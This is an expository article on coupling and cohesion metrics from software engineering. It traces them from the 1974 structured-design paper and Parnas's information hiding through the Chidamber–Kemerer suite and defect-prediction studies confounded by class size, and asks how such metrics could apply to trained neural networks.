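# Coupling and cohesion metrics from software engineering, applied to learned networks

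## What coupling, cohesion and a learned network are

Coupling is how much one part of a system depends on another, and cohesion is how much the contents of a single part belong together. Both terms come from software engineering, where low coupling and high cohesion have been considered good design since the 1970s. Tools now compute both from source code. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026), for example, collects them for scientific programs written in C and C++. Other researchers compute similar quantities on neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence. Programmers deliberately divide a program into parts, but nobody does this for the inside of a neural network, which training produces as a large mass of numbers, so it is unclear what such metrics would measure there.

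### Modules, coupling and cohesion in 1974

The classic account of coupling and cohesion is *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974), published in the IBM Systems Journal. It presented the results of nearly ten years of work by Larry Constantine, who had noticed that the programs easiest to write and change consisted of simple, independent modules. The paper defined a module as a sequence of program statements that other parts of the program can invoke by name, which in practice is a subroutine. Later writers apply the word to classes and files, and it can also describe any set of parts that someone treats as one unit, including a set of neurons.

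In their best example, a module called GETCOMM fetches the next command from a terminal by calling READT, which reads one line. READT gets the terminal's address from TERMADDR, a variable inside GETCOMM. Later, someone adds GETDATA, a module that reads lines of data from a different terminal. To use READT, GETDATA must first overwrite TERMADDR, so the next time GETCOMM runs, it reads from the wrong terminal. Restoring the old value afterwards is not a reliable fix, since the two modules may run at the same time. The solution is to pass the address to READT as an argument with each call. Some coupling remains, because READT still depends on its caller for an address, but it now receives that address through a declared input instead of reading a variable inside another module.

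On this account, coupling depends on how complicated the connection is, whether it refers to a module as a whole or to something inside it, and what passes through it. Plain data couples modules least. A switch that controls what the other module does couples them more, and code that rewrites another module's code couples them most. Because so many factors are involved, Stevens and colleagues thought a simple index of coupling would be hard to establish. They did count the paths along which errors and changes can travel when modules share memory. If *M* modules share *N* variables, there are *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) such paths, so three modules sharing 25 variables have 150.

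For cohesion they gave a ranking with six levels, from the weakest tie between a module's elements to the strongest.

| Level | What ties the elements together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidental | Nothing meaningful | Four instructions that happened to recur in several places |
| Logical | A similar kind of task | Edit all data |
| Temporal | A similar kind of task, at the same moment | Initialization |
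| Communicational | The same input or output data | Print and punch the output file |
| Sequential | The output of one is the input of the next | Read next transaction and update master file |
| Functional | One single function | Compute square root |

A designer places a module on this scale by writing one sentence that describes what the module does. If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module probably performs more than one function. A version of GETCOMM that returns either a parsed or an unparsed command, depending on a switch its caller sets, fails this test. Splitting it into two modules raises cohesion, because each has a single function, and lowers coupling, because it removes the switch.

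All this was based on experience and argument. According to a footnote in the paper, the method had not gone through any formal IBM test. It was a hypothesis that cohesive modules would contain fewer faults, and in *A Unified Framework For Cohesion Measurement In Object Oriented Systems*, Briand, Daly and Wüst still describe it as a hypothesis with some empirical support.

### Hiding decisions behind an interface

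The 1974 paper is mostly about judging a division into modules by its connections. David Parnas had already proposed a rule for choosing a division in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

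The first design follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, rotation, alphabetizing and output, and a fifth to run them in sequence. These modules work directly on the text in memory, which is packed four characters to a machine word. The second design adds a module that only stores lines. Other modules get a character by calling the function CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*, so they don't depend on how the characters are packed.

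Parnas then considered decisions that a programmer might later want to change. A new input format means changing one module in either design. Packing the characters differently, or no longer keeping all the lines in memory at once, means changing every module in the first design and one in the second. Storing the rotations differently means changing three modules in the first design (rotation, alphabetizing and output) and one in the second.

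Parnas therefore proposed a criterion he called information hiding, in which the designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and designs each module to hide one of them from the rest. What remains visible is the module's interface, the declared set of things that other modules may rely on, which should reveal as little as possible. Parnas faulted his own second design for revealing too much, because it specified the order in which its rotation module would supply the rotations. No user of the module needed that guarantee, and it ruled out a version that would produce the rotations in alphabetical order from the start.

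Parnas pointed out in the paper that the two designs might yield identical programs once assembled for the machine. The independence he cared about exists in the source text that people read and change, and it can vanish from the code that runs. This matters for neural networks because a trained network exists only in the form that runs, with no source text specifying which parts may rely on which.

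### One concept at two scales

If a programmer merges GETCOMM and READT into one module, the reference to TERMADDR stops counting as coupling and starts counting towards cohesion, though no instruction has changed. Homay (2025) concludes in *The Mythical Good Software* that cohesion is coupling inside a module, and that treating the two as separate subjects was a fundamental error. The Design Pattern Evangelist Blog (2024) describes coupling as dependence on things far away and cohesion as dependence on things nearby. In a newsletter post, *coupling and cohesion*, Kent Beck, a programmer and writer on software design, distinguishes them by the cost of changes. Coupling measures how far a change spreads across elements, and cohesion measures what the change costs within one. Stevens and colleagues had already linked the two in 1974, when they recommended stronger ties inside modules as a way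 to reduce coupling between them.

This seems right in that both measures start from the same links, and the module boundaries decide which links count toward which measure. But one number can't replace the other. Anyone can bring coupling down to zero by putting the whole program into one module, and only a measure of cohesion would reveal the problem. Improving one can also worsen the other. Homay describes a set of operations that work independently but must run in a fixed order for business reasons. A module that contains all of them has low cohesion. Giving each its own module raises cohesion, but the program then needs extra machinery to keep them in order, which adds coupling.

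### What training produces

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Take a small one that reads handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A layer of 100 neurons turns these into 100 new numbers, and a second layer of 10 neurons turns the 100 into ten scores, one for each digit. A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic:

*a*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

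Here *a*ᵢ is the output, or activation, of neuron *i* in the layer before (for the first layer, the value of a pixel). The weight *w*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly neuron *i* influences neuron *j*, and *b*ⱼ is a constant. The function *f* is usually simple, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero, and the final layer often omits it. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each image. This network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. Large language models have billions of weights and more elaborate layers, but they are built from the same basic components.

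Training begins with random weights. The network processes images whose correct labels are known, and a formula called the loss condenses its errors into one number. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss *L* with respect to each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. A computer repeats this many thousands of times.

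No one decides what neuron 37 is for. An ordinary loss depends only on the network's final scores, so two networks that produce the same scores have the same loss, even if one is neatly compartmentalized inside and the other is tangled. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that modularity lets engineers reason about ordinary software one piece at a time, but they typically have to treat a network as one monolithic function, so methods such as repairing or verifying a single component do not carry over naturally. Networks are divided into layers, but these are stages of processing, much like the modules in Parnas's flowchart design, and Parnas thought it was almost always wrong to start by dividing a system into such stages.

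### Programs and networks as graphs

*Property-Based Software Engineering Measurement* (Briand, Morasca and Basili, 1996) defines a software system as a pair ⟨*E*, *R*⟩, where *E* is a set of elements and *R* is a set of relationships between them. This is a directed graph, and it is general enough to describe a learned network too. In software, the elements might be subroutines, with an arrow wherever one calls another. In a learned network, they might be neurons, with an arrow for every weight. Cohesion and coupling are defined only once the system has been divided into modules, with each element assigned to exactly one. Cohesion then depends on the relationships within a module, and coupling on those between modules.

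Briand, Morasca and Basili also listed properties that any such measure should have. Coupling is zero when no relationship crosses a boundary, and an extra crossing never lowers it. When two unrelated modules merge, the coupling of the result is the sum of their couplings. Cohesion has a fixed maximum, so that large and small modules are comparable, and merging two unrelated modules cannot raise cohesion above that of the more cohesive one. They regarded these properties as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure can have them all and still be useless.

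In an ordinary layer, every neuron links to every neuron in the next layer, so researchers have to group neurons by the strengths of their links, called weights, rather than by which links exist. For example, if neurons A and B feed neurons C and D, the weights might be 3.0 from A to C, 3.0 from B to D, 0.1 from A to D and 0.2 from B to C. Grouping A with C and B with D gives a total weight of 6.0 inside the groups and 0.3 between them. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 0.3 inside and 6.0 between. Graph modularity and normalized cut, two scores from graph theory, are both calculated from totals like these.

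The other difficulty is that a weight is a poor measure of dependence. If *f* replaces negative sums with zero, one can change the totals in the graph without changing the network's function, by multiplying a neuron's constant and all the weights into it by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its graph contains groups with denser connections inside than between them. Functional modularity means that components are somewhat independent and specialized in what they do. A graph of the weights gives direct evidence only of structural modularity. Evidence of functional modularity has to come from the network's behaviour, for instance from ablation, which is switching off part of the network and measuring what changes.

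### Three tests for a metric

Any graph with a partition yields numbers, whether or not they mean anything. Software engineers met this problem long before anyone applied their metrics to networks. El Emam (2000), in *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, required evidence that a metric measures what it purports to measure, that it goes together with some outcome of practical importance, and that it improves on the metrics people already have. With the last requirement narrowed to the cheapest rival of all, size, this gives three tests that apply to a program and a network alike:

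1. The metric measures the kind of independence that its name implies.
2. The metric predicts an outcome that someone cares about.
3. The metric still predicts that outcome once size is known.

If rescaling a neuron changes a coupling score but not what the network computes, the score is measuring something other than how much the network's parts depend on each other.

For software, the usual outcome in the second test is fault-proneness, the probability that a class or file contains at least one recorded defect. In the theory El Emam sets out, coupling should predict fault-proneness because tangled structure puts a heavier mental burden on the people who write, test and maintain a component, and people under that burden make mistakes. Gradient descent has no such burden, because it adjusts all 79,400 weights of the digit reader in one step whether or not the network is tangled. So the software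 evidence, however good, gives little reason by itself to expect that a highly coupled network will make more errors. But people do face this burden when they try to understand a network, repair it or remove something from it. The more promising outcomes therefore relate to that work, such as whether ablating a group of neurons damages one ability and spares the others, or whether a change to one part stays in that part.

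The third test is there because large modules tend to score high on everything. They contain more faults, simply because there is more in them to get wrong, and they have more links to the outside. The adding-up property of coupling nearly guarantees the latter. A metric may therefore appear to predict faults when it is only a roundabout way of counting lines of code. The standard remedy is to put both quantities into one statistical model. With a metric *M* and size *S*, the probability *π* that a module is faulty becomes

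*π* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*M* + *β*₂*S*))

and the question is whether *β*₁ remains clearly different from zero with *S* in the formula. El Emam considered size the minimum that any study must control for, and he had reason to: when El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, made the adjustment, every metric they examined lost its association with faults.

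In a network, the size of a group is the number of neurons or weights in it. Switching off a large group usually does more damage than switching off a small one, however they are connected, so a fair comparison is between the group a metric picks out and random groups of the same size.

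## The Chidamber and Kemerer metrics and their first tests against defects

In 1974, Stevens and colleagues doubted that anyone could establish a simple index of coupling. Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer developed a first version of their metrics suite with a team of working software engineers and presented it in *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design* (1991). The version they published in 1994 has six metrics that a tool can compute from source code, two of them for coupling and one for cohesion. By 2001 the suite was by far the most popular set of metrics for object-oriented programs, and most commercial measurement tools collected it, according to El Emam's *Object-Oriented Metrics*.

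In an object-oriented program the module is a class, which combines data fields with the subroutines that work on them, called methods. A class for bank accounts might have a field for the balance and methods for depositing and withdrawing money. A class can also inherit from another class. For example, a savings account class declared as a child of the bank account class gets all its parent's fields and methods and can add its own.

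### Six numbers for a class

Coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes to which a class is coupled. Two classes are coupled when a method of either one uses a method or field of the other. The direction of use doesn't matter, and thirty calls to another class add as much to CBO as one. The 1991 version excluded coupling between classes related by inheritance, while the 1994 version includes it. Chidamber and Kemerer reasoned that a class coupled to many others is harder to reuse and more sensitive to changes in the rest of the design.

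Response for a class (RFC) is the number of methods that might run when something calls on the class. With *M* as the set of the class's own methods and *R*ᵢ as the set of methods that method *i* calls,

RFC = |*M* ∪ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ|

A class with four methods that together call three methods of other classes has an RFC of 7. The formula counts only methods that the class calls directly, though a variant also counts all those called indirectly. RFC partly measures size, since each method in the class adds one even if it calls nothing.

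Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) is an inverse measure, so a high value means low cohesion. Take every pair of methods in the class. Let *P* be the number of pairs that have no field in common and *Q* the number that share at least one. Then

LCOM = *P* − *Q* if *P* > *Q*, and 0 otherwise

with *P* set to zero if none of the methods uses any field.

The other three metrics are simpler. Weighted methods per class (WMC) is the sum of the complexities of a class's methods, or the number of methods if each has a weight of one. Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) is the length of the longest path from the class up to the root of its inheritance tree. Number of children (NOC) is the number of classes that inherit directly from the class.

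Suppose a class has three fields, *a*, *b* and *c*, and four methods. M1 uses *a*, M2 uses *a* and *b*, and M3 and M4 both use *c*. Of the six pairs of methods, two share a field (M1 and M2 share *a*, M3 and M4 share *c*) and four share none, so LCOM is 4 − 2 = 2.

A designer might take this as a reason to split the class, putting M1 and M2 in one new class and M3 and M4 in another. Each new class then has only one pair of methods, which share a field, so LCOM falls to 0 in both. The effect on CBO depends on which calls the methods make and receive. Suppose M2 calls M4, and one outside class calls both M1 and M3. Before the split, the original class and the outside class are coupled only to each other, so each has a CBO of 1. Afterwards there are three classes, each coupled to the other two, so each has a CBO of 2. But if M2 does not call M4, and one outside class uses M1 while a different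 one uses M3, the original class has a CBO of 2 and each half has a CBO of only 1. In that case the split improves both metrics, as one would hope when the two halves of a class are unrelated.

### What LCOM misses

Setting negative LCOM values to zero discards a lot of information. Suppose a class has four methods in a chain, where only neighboring methods share a field. Three pairs share a field and three don't, so LCOM is 0. It is also 0 if all four methods use every field in the class.

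Longer chains have the opposite problem, because their score rises with the number of methods even though their structure stays much the same. A chain of *n* methods, for *n* of at least 4, has an LCOM of (*n* − 1)(*n* − 4)/2, which gives 2, 5, 9 and 14 for chains of five, six, seven and eight methods. Briand and colleagues report these values for a family of classes that Hitz and Montazeri constructed to show the problem. The same survey gives another example, in which two classes both score 8. In the first, 1 pair of methods out of 10 shares a field, and in the second, 10 pairs out of 28 do, so most people would call the second more cohesive.

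LCOM is also 0, the best possible score, when none of a class's methods uses a field. If a class has four such methods and a programmer edits one to use a field, all six pairs of methods now count as sharing nothing and LCOM jumps to 6. This breaks the requirement that an added relationship must never reduce cohesion. Ordinary programming habits also distort the score. Many classes have small access methods that each read or write a single field, and two access methods for different fields count as sharing nothing. Other methods that reach the data through these access methods may not refer to any field directly, which makes the class look even less cohesive.

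Researchers responded with new formulas, and by 1998 Briand and colleagues had found 15 cohesion measures for object-oriented programs. Some of the variety came from the 1991 definition of LCOM, "the number of disjoint sets formed by the intersection of the *n* sets" of fields, which readers interpreted differently. The table shows seven of the measures for the worked class, first as it stands and then with M2 calling M4, assuming that other classes can call all four methods.

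| Measure | What it computes | Worked class | With M2 calling M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCOM1 | Pairs of methods with no common field | 4 | 4 |
| LCOM2 (the 1994 formula) | Those pairs minus the pairs with a common field, with a floor of 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LCOM3 | Separate groups of methods, where a common field links two methods | 2 | 2 |
| LCOM4 | The same, but a call also links two methods | 2 | 1 |
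| LCOM5 | Distance from a class in which every method uses every field (0 is best) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tight class cohesion (TCC) | Share of pairs with a common field, used directly or through calls | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Loose class cohesion (LCC) | The same, but also counting pairs linked through other methods | 0.33 | 1 |

LCOM5 is (*m* − *k*)/(*m* − 1) for a class with *m* methods, where *k* is the average number of methods that use each field. Here *m* is 4 and *k* is 5/3.

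A single call from M2 to M4 leaves four of the measures unchanged but raises LCC from 0.33 to its maximum. Whether the class needs splitting therefore depends on whether we define cohesion to count a call as a connection between methods. The newer measures also have weaknesses. A constructor, the method that gives fields their starting values, usually uses all of them, so it links every method that uses any field and raises LCC to its maximum. Bieman and Kang, who proposed TCC and LCC, excluded constructors for this reason. A class gets the best LCOM5 score when every method uses every field, but Briand and colleagues note that nobody knows whether such a design is desirable.

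A tool's LCOM may not be the metric that Chidamber and Kemerer defined. SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, the documentation page of a commercial code analyser, lists PercentLackOfCohesion as its LCOM, whereas the 1994 formula gives a difference between two counts and has no upper limit.

### How far the rivals agree

Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues (2016), in *An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation*, measured the disagreement between cohesion metrics on real code. They used a program that automatically refactors Java code, making small changes to its structure without changing what it does. One such change moves a method from a class down to the child classes that need it. After each change, they recomputed five cohesion metrics, including TCC and LCOM5. In their first experiment, they applied 3,451 refactorings to eight open-source programs. Five metrics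 form ten pairs, so this gave 34,510 comparisons.

In 45% of the comparisons the two metrics agreed, in that both improved, both worsened or both stayed the same. In 17% one changed and the other did not. In the remaining 38% one showed an improvement in cohesion and the other a decline. Some pairs agreed much more than others. TCC had a rank correlation of 0.60 with a newer metric called LSCC, but 0.01 with another called CC. CC and LCOM5 had a correlation of 0.72, which should have been negative because LCOM5 measures lack of cohesion.

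The 38% figure partly reflects how the experiment selected its changes. The program kept a refactoring only if it improved at least one of the five metrics. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues expected most random refactorings to worsen all five, which would have counted as agreement, so ordinary edits may well produce less conflict between the metrics. But a developer who refactors to raise a cohesion score selects changes in the same way, and the choice of metric then often determines whether a change looks good or bad.

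These formulas would be of little use on an ordinary neural network layer. If one treats the neurons as methods and their inputs as fields, each of the 100 neurons in the digit reader's first layer uses all 784 pixels. The layer therefore gets perfect scores, an LCOM of 0 and a TCC of 1, both before and after training.

### Eight student teams and one video shop

*A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, by Basili, Briand and Melo (1995, journal version 1996), is the best-known early test of the suite against defects. From September to December 1994, eight randomly formed teams of students in a graduate course at the University of Maryland each wrote a C++ program from the same requirements. The program had to manage the customers, rentals and returns of an imaginary video rental business. A separate group of experienced professionals then tested all eight programs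 according to similar plans and reported the faults, which the students repaired. Basili and colleagues adjusted the metrics slightly for C++ and computed them from the code as it stood before testing. Of the 180 classes, 58 had at least one fault.

For each metric they fitted a logistic regression, the S-shaped formula from the first section, with that metric as the only predictor, so they did not control for size. The table shows the factor by which one extra unit of the metric multiplies the odds that a class is faulty, calculated from their coefficients. The *p*-value is roughly the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if the metric and faults were unrelated.

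| Metric | Odds of a fault, per extra unit | *p*, all 180 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | × 1.15 | below 0.0001 |
| RFC | × 1.09 | below 0.0001 |
| DIT | × 1.62 | below 0.0001 |
| WMC | × 1.02 | 0.06 |
| NOC | × 0.03 | below 0.0001 |
| LCOM | Not significant | Not reported |

Classes with higher CBO or RFC were more likely to have faults, as the theory predicted. The median class had a CBO of 5, and going from 5 to 10 roughly doubled the odds of a fault. CBO's association with faults was stronger among user interface classes, where each additional coupled class multiplied the odds by 1.33. Basili and colleagues could not explain why. Each metric on its own left most of the uncertainty about faults unexplained. CBO accounted for about 7% of it across all classes. Among the interface classes, RFC accounted for 36% and CBO for 17%. Among classes that the students had written from scratch or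 changed extensively, RFC accounted for 25% and CBO for 2%.

Classes with more children (a higher NOC) had fewer faults, the opposite of what was predicted. Basili and colleagues attributed this to reuse. Classes that the teams had taken unchanged from a library tended to have many children, and reused code had fewer faults. In any case, few classes had more than one child.

Cohesion did much worse than coupling, since LCOM had no significant association with faults in any group of classes. The median LCOM was 0 and the maximum 426. Most classes had nearly the same score and a few had very high ones, so the metric could not separate faulty classes from sound ones. Basili and colleagues blamed the floor at zero, which gave the same score to classes with very different cohesion. Their study is a fair test of the 1994 formula, but it provides very little evidence about whether cohesion itself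 matters.

Basili and colleagues also combined several metrics into one model, which retained DIT, RFC, NOC and CBO, together with a variable for how much of the class the team had reused. It flagged 80 classes as faulty, of which 48 were, and those 48 contained 250 of the 268 faults. A rival model used traditional code metrics: the depth of nested statements and the numbers of function declarations and function calls. It flagged 112 classes, of which 51 were faulty, and those 51 contained 231 faults. They concluded that the design metrics were the better predictors, and a manager deciding what to inspect would prefer the first list. But the comparison favored the design metrics, because only their model included reuse, which was a strong predictor by itself. Both models were also tested on the same classes they had been fitted to, which usually makes a model look better than it would on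 new code.

The *p*-values in the table are also suspect, and probably too small, because Basili and colleagues weighted each faulty class by its number of faults. They treated each detection as an independent event, so 180 classes count as 390 observations, but several faults in one badly written class are unlikely to be independent. The strongest associations might well remain significant after a correction.

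The study counted only faults that testers found, so a class their tests never exercised would have appeared fault-free. A class that many others call probably ran more often during testing, and this alone could have exposed more of its faults. The programs were also small, and were written in four months by students who did not need any experience of object-oriented design to take the course.

### Professional code and faults from users

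*Investigating Quality Factors in Object-Oriented Designs*, a 1999 study by Briand and Wüst, examined a system written by professionals instead of students, using faults reported by users instead of testers. The system, LALO, was about 40,000 lines of C++ that a research centre in Montreal had developed and maintained since 1993. Its developers all had several years of experience. Users around the world reported problems over about a year, and the developers traced them to particular classes. Of the 83 classes analysed, 55% had at least one fault.

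Briand and Wüst tested most of the coupling and cohesion measures then in the literature and compared the results with an earlier analysis of student systems from Maryland. In both settings, the main factor behind fault-proneness appeared to be method invocations, the number of calls a class's methods make to other methods. CBO counts the classes a class is coupled to rather than the calls, so RFC comes closer to measuring this factor. Other results differed between the two settings, and Briand and Wüst concluded that no universal laws govern quality and that each organization has to build its own model from its own data.

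El Emam gives an example of such a model, from a Java application. The probability *π* that a class has a fault is

*π* = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3.97 + 0.464 NAI + 1.47 OCMEC + 1.06 DIT))

where NAI is the number of fields the class defines and OCMEC is the number of other classes with methods that take this class as an input. A class with three fields, no ancestors and one such dependent has a predicted probability of 0.25. With a second dependent it rises to 0.59, well past the level of 0.33 at which the model's developers recommended special attention. All three quantities are available from a high-level design, so a team could in principle apply the model before writing the code.

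Li and Henry had already tested the suite in 1993 against an outcome other than faults. According to Basili and colleagues, it predicted how often programmers changed each class during maintenance of two commercial systems.

The later work addresses the objections about using students and counting only faults found in testing. It does not show that coupling causes faults, because in all these studies the programmers gave each class the coupling its job seemed to need. If a class has a difficult job, it may need many ties to other classes and its programmers may also make many mistakes, in which case removing the ties would not prevent the mistakes. Class size is the simplest candidate for a common cause, and Basili and colleagues did not control for it.

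## A telecommunications framework in which class size explained the results

Large classes tend to have both more faults and more ties to other classes, so coupling can look harmful even if it does no harm. Suppose a system has 100 small classes, 20 of them with high coupling, and 100 large classes, 80 of them with high coupling. If 10% of the small classes and 40% of the large ones are faulty, whatever their coupling, then 34% of all high-coupling classes are faulty, compared with 16% of the rest.

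| | High coupling: faulty / total | Low coupling: faulty / total |
|---|---|---|
| Small classes | 2 / 20 (10%) | 8 / 80 (10%) |
| Large classes | 32 / 80 (40%) | 8 / 20 (40%) |
| All classes | 34 / 100 (34%) | 16 / 100 (16%) |

Coupling makes no difference to the fault rate among the small classes or among the large ones. In the pooled row, high-coupling classes are faulty more than twice as often as the others because most of them are large. This is size confounding, and anyone who records only coupling and faults will see only the pooled result.

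El Emam and colleagues had reason to suspect that class size explained earlier results. In the student programs from Maryland, the rank correlation with class size was 0.32 for CBO, the count of coupled classes, and 0.39 for RFC, the count of methods that might run. Among other coupling metrics too, those with stronger links to size tended to have stronger links to faults.

### The framework with and without size

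El Emam and colleagues tested the suspicion on a C++ framework for telecommunications software, which handles jobs such as routing messages and managing shared memory. Motorola had used the framework in its Iridium satellite phone system, and Ericsson had used it to monitor switches. They analysed 174 classes, written by 14 programmers, that a commercial switching product was reusing. Users of the framework reported failures in the field, and the developers recorded the reason for every change in version control. From these records, El Emam and colleagues identified 192 faults in 70 of the classes.

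For each metric, they fitted two logistic regressions. The first had the metric as its only predictor, as in the earlier studies, and the second added the number of non-comment lines of code. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation. NMA is the number of methods a class adds to those it inherits.

| Metric | Rank correlation with size | Odds factor, metric alone | Odds factor, size in the model |
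|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| NMA | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

CBO, RFC, WMC and NMA were each significantly associated with faults when tested alone, and LCOM was borderline. With class size in the model, none of the five was significant, including the two whose factors fell well below 1. Size remained significant every time, with a factor between 1.9 and 2.8. Depth of inheritance and the average number of inputs per method were not associated with faults even when tested alone. El Emam and colleagues dropped three other metrics because they were zero for nearly every class.

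They also checked whether the result might be misleading. When two predictors rise and fall together, as RFC and size do here, a regression has trouble separating their effects, and both coefficients can become unreliable. The condition number, a standard diagnostic for this problem, stayed below 8, where values above 30 indicate trouble. The conclusions also held when they took logarithms of the variables, and when they accounted for who wrote each class, which they could do for 159 of the 174 classes.

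Although size explained the metrics' associations with faults, each model accounted for only 6% or 7% of the uncertainty about which classes were faulty, even with size included. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another group's data on 32 classes from a real-time telecommunications system. Several counts taken from the design, such as the number of states a class can be in, were still associated with defects after they controlled for size, and they did not conclude that every design metric is only a measure of size. The study appeared as a report in 1999, and El Emam and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2001, with S. N. Rai as a fourth author.

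### A second system in which coupling survived

The same four people soon reported a contrary result. In *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (1999) examined another C++ telecommunications system. Six developers had worked on the system, which had been running at sites around the world for about seven years. Of its 85 classes, 31 had at least one fault that had caused a failure in the field.

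The study started with 24 metrics: the six from Chidamber and Kemerer and 18 that count particular kinds of coupling. Eight of the 18 were zero for all or nearly all classes, which left 16 metrics to test. After controlling for class size, five were significantly associated with faults, although the paper's abstract reports only four. All five measure coupling. Sixteen tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive, so chance is unlikely to explain all five. CBO and two of the others would remain significant even with the threshold divided by 16 to account for the number of tests.

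Three of the five measure export coupling, or how much other classes use a given class. They added nothing once CBO was in the model, which left CBO and ACMIC (ancestor class-method import coupling). ACMIC counts the cases in which a method of a class takes one of the class's ancestors as an input. For example, if a savings account class inherits from a bank account class, its method for transferring money in from any bank account adds one to the savings account class's ACMIC. Only 27 of the 85 classes had an ACMIC above zero.

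To test how well the metrics predicted faults, El Emam and colleagues left out one class at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing class. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen faulty class got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Guessing would give 50%. Size and CBO together gave 79%, and adding ACMIC raised this to 81%. They did not give the figure for size alone, which is the comparison a manager would most want, but adding CBO to a model that contained only size greatly improved its fit. In the final model, size no longer had a significant association with faults.

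After controlling for class size, CBO was clearly associated with faults in the second system but not in the framework. Part of the reason may be that CBO varied too little in the framework to give a precise estimate. The published coefficients imply a standard deviation of only about 1.2 classes there, compared with 9.2 in the second system. The framework's coefficient and *p*-value imply a 95% interval from a 26% fall to a 41% rise in the odds of a fault for each additional coupled class. The second system's estimate, a 20% rise, is well inside that interval, so the two studies do not really conflict on CBO. The framework gives only weak evidence that CBO is merely a stand-in for size.

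The systems may also have differed in the kind of coupling that mattered. In the second system, CBO varied with the export metrics, so classes that many others used accounted for much of its variation. El Emam later compared three studies that controlled for size and found that the kind of coupling associated with faults differed between systems. He thought this probably reflected the systems' overall design. For example, taking unrelated classes as inputs was associated with faults in two Java systems but not in the C++ one. LCOM had no effect in any of the three studies that tested it.

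Inheritance depth may confound ACMIC, since a class deep in an inheritance tree has more ancestors to refer to. In *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics on a Commercial Java Application*, Glasberg, El Emam and colleagues (2000) tested metrics of this kind on an XML editor and found no association between coupling to ancestors and faults once they controlled for inheritance depth. An association that remains after controlling for size may therefore still be due to another variable.

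### When the control removes a real effect

In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, a reply to the framework study, Evanco (2003) objected to treating size as a confounding variable. A confounding variable has to come causally before the variable it confounds, and Evanco argued that size does not, because people can measure many design metrics before they can measure size. For example, a designer can count the classes that a planned class will refer to, but there are no lines to count until someone writes the code. Evanco added that a model that includes both size and design metrics may be misspecified and internally inconsistent.

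The causal order matters because coupling may make classes larger. A class that uses ten others needs code to prepare what it sends them and handle what they return, and that code can contain faults. In that case, size is a mediator, a step on the path from coupling to faults, and controlling for it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Controlling for class size can hide an effect of coupling. In the invented table, 80 of the 100 high-coupling classes are large, compared with 20 of the 100 low-coupling ones. Suppose coupling caused this difference in size. The numbers in the table would stay the same, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, reducing coupling in the first group to the level of the second would have cut its fault rate from 34% to 16%. A regression that included size would still estimate the effect of coupling as zero.

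No regression on these numbers can distinguish the two accounts. If the job a class has to do determines both its size and its coupling, controlling for size is correct. If coupling adds code, controlling for size hides part of coupling's real effect. If both are true, the control removes some confounding and some of the real effect. An experiment could separate them by reducing coupling in a random selection of classes, leaving the others alone and counting the faults that appear later. None of the studies in this dispute did this.

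Evanco's argument from timing is not decisive either, because the order in which people can measure two things need not be the order in which one causes the other. How much a class has to do is largely settled before anyone can count its couplings or lines, and the line count may just be a late measurement of how much it has to do. This argument applies less to a trained network, where the designers fix the number of neurons before training and shuffling the weights provides a comparable control.

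Controlling for size raises a further difficulty for RFC, which is itself partly a measure of size. If RFC rises while the number of lines stays fixed, the same amount of code must contain more methods or more calls. It is reasonable to ask whether that leads to faults, but this is a different question from whether classes with a high RFC are risky.

A manager who only wants to know which classes to inspect can ignore the causal question. Lines of code are easy to count, so another metric is worth collecting only if it improves on them, and a model that includes size is the right way to test that. A designer deciding whether to reduce coupling needs to know its whole effect, including any part that works through size.

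### Later tests on open-source systems

Zhou, Leung and Xu (2009) partly answered the objection about timing in *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size*. They studied how prone classes in Eclipse, a large open-source programming environment, were to change rather than to faults. They found confounding with all three of their size measures, two of which are available during high-level design, before there is any code. Ignoring size generally exaggerated the associations between the metrics and proneness to change, and for many metrics size accounted for the whole association or reversed its direction. The confounding therefore does not depend on counting lines of finished code, though size measured from the design could still be partly a consequence of coupling.

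In 2014, Zhou and other colleagues studied faults again, this time in six open-source systems. They used the Sobel test, which estimates the part of an association that runs through a third variable and checks whether it differs from zero. For most metrics, the part that ran through class size differed from zero, and they too recommended controlling for size.

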